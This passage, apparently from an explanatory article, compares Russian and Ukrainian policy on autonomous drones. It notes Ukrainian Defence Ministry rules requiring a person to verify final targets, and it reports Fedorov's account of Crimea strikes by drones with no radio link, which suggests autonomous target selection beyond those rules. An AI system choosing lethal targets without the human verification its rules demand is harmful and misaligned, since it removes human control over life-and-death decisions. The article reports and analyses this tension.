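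Russia has said more about what it opposes than about what it allows its own army to do. At the November conference, its delegates cited a 2024 paper in which Russia argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. If Russia has a rule on when its drones may choose their own targets, that rule is not widely known.

Ukraine's position is also unclear. UNITED24 Media reports that Defence Ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stage of an interception. The same article states that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both could be true if the ministry has internal orders but no public doctrine.

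Fedorov's account of the strikes in Crimea is hard to reconcile with those rules, because a person can't verify the final target of a drone that has no radio connection. The ministry may have exempted tests or changed the rules without announcing it, or the drone's developers may have ignored the rules.
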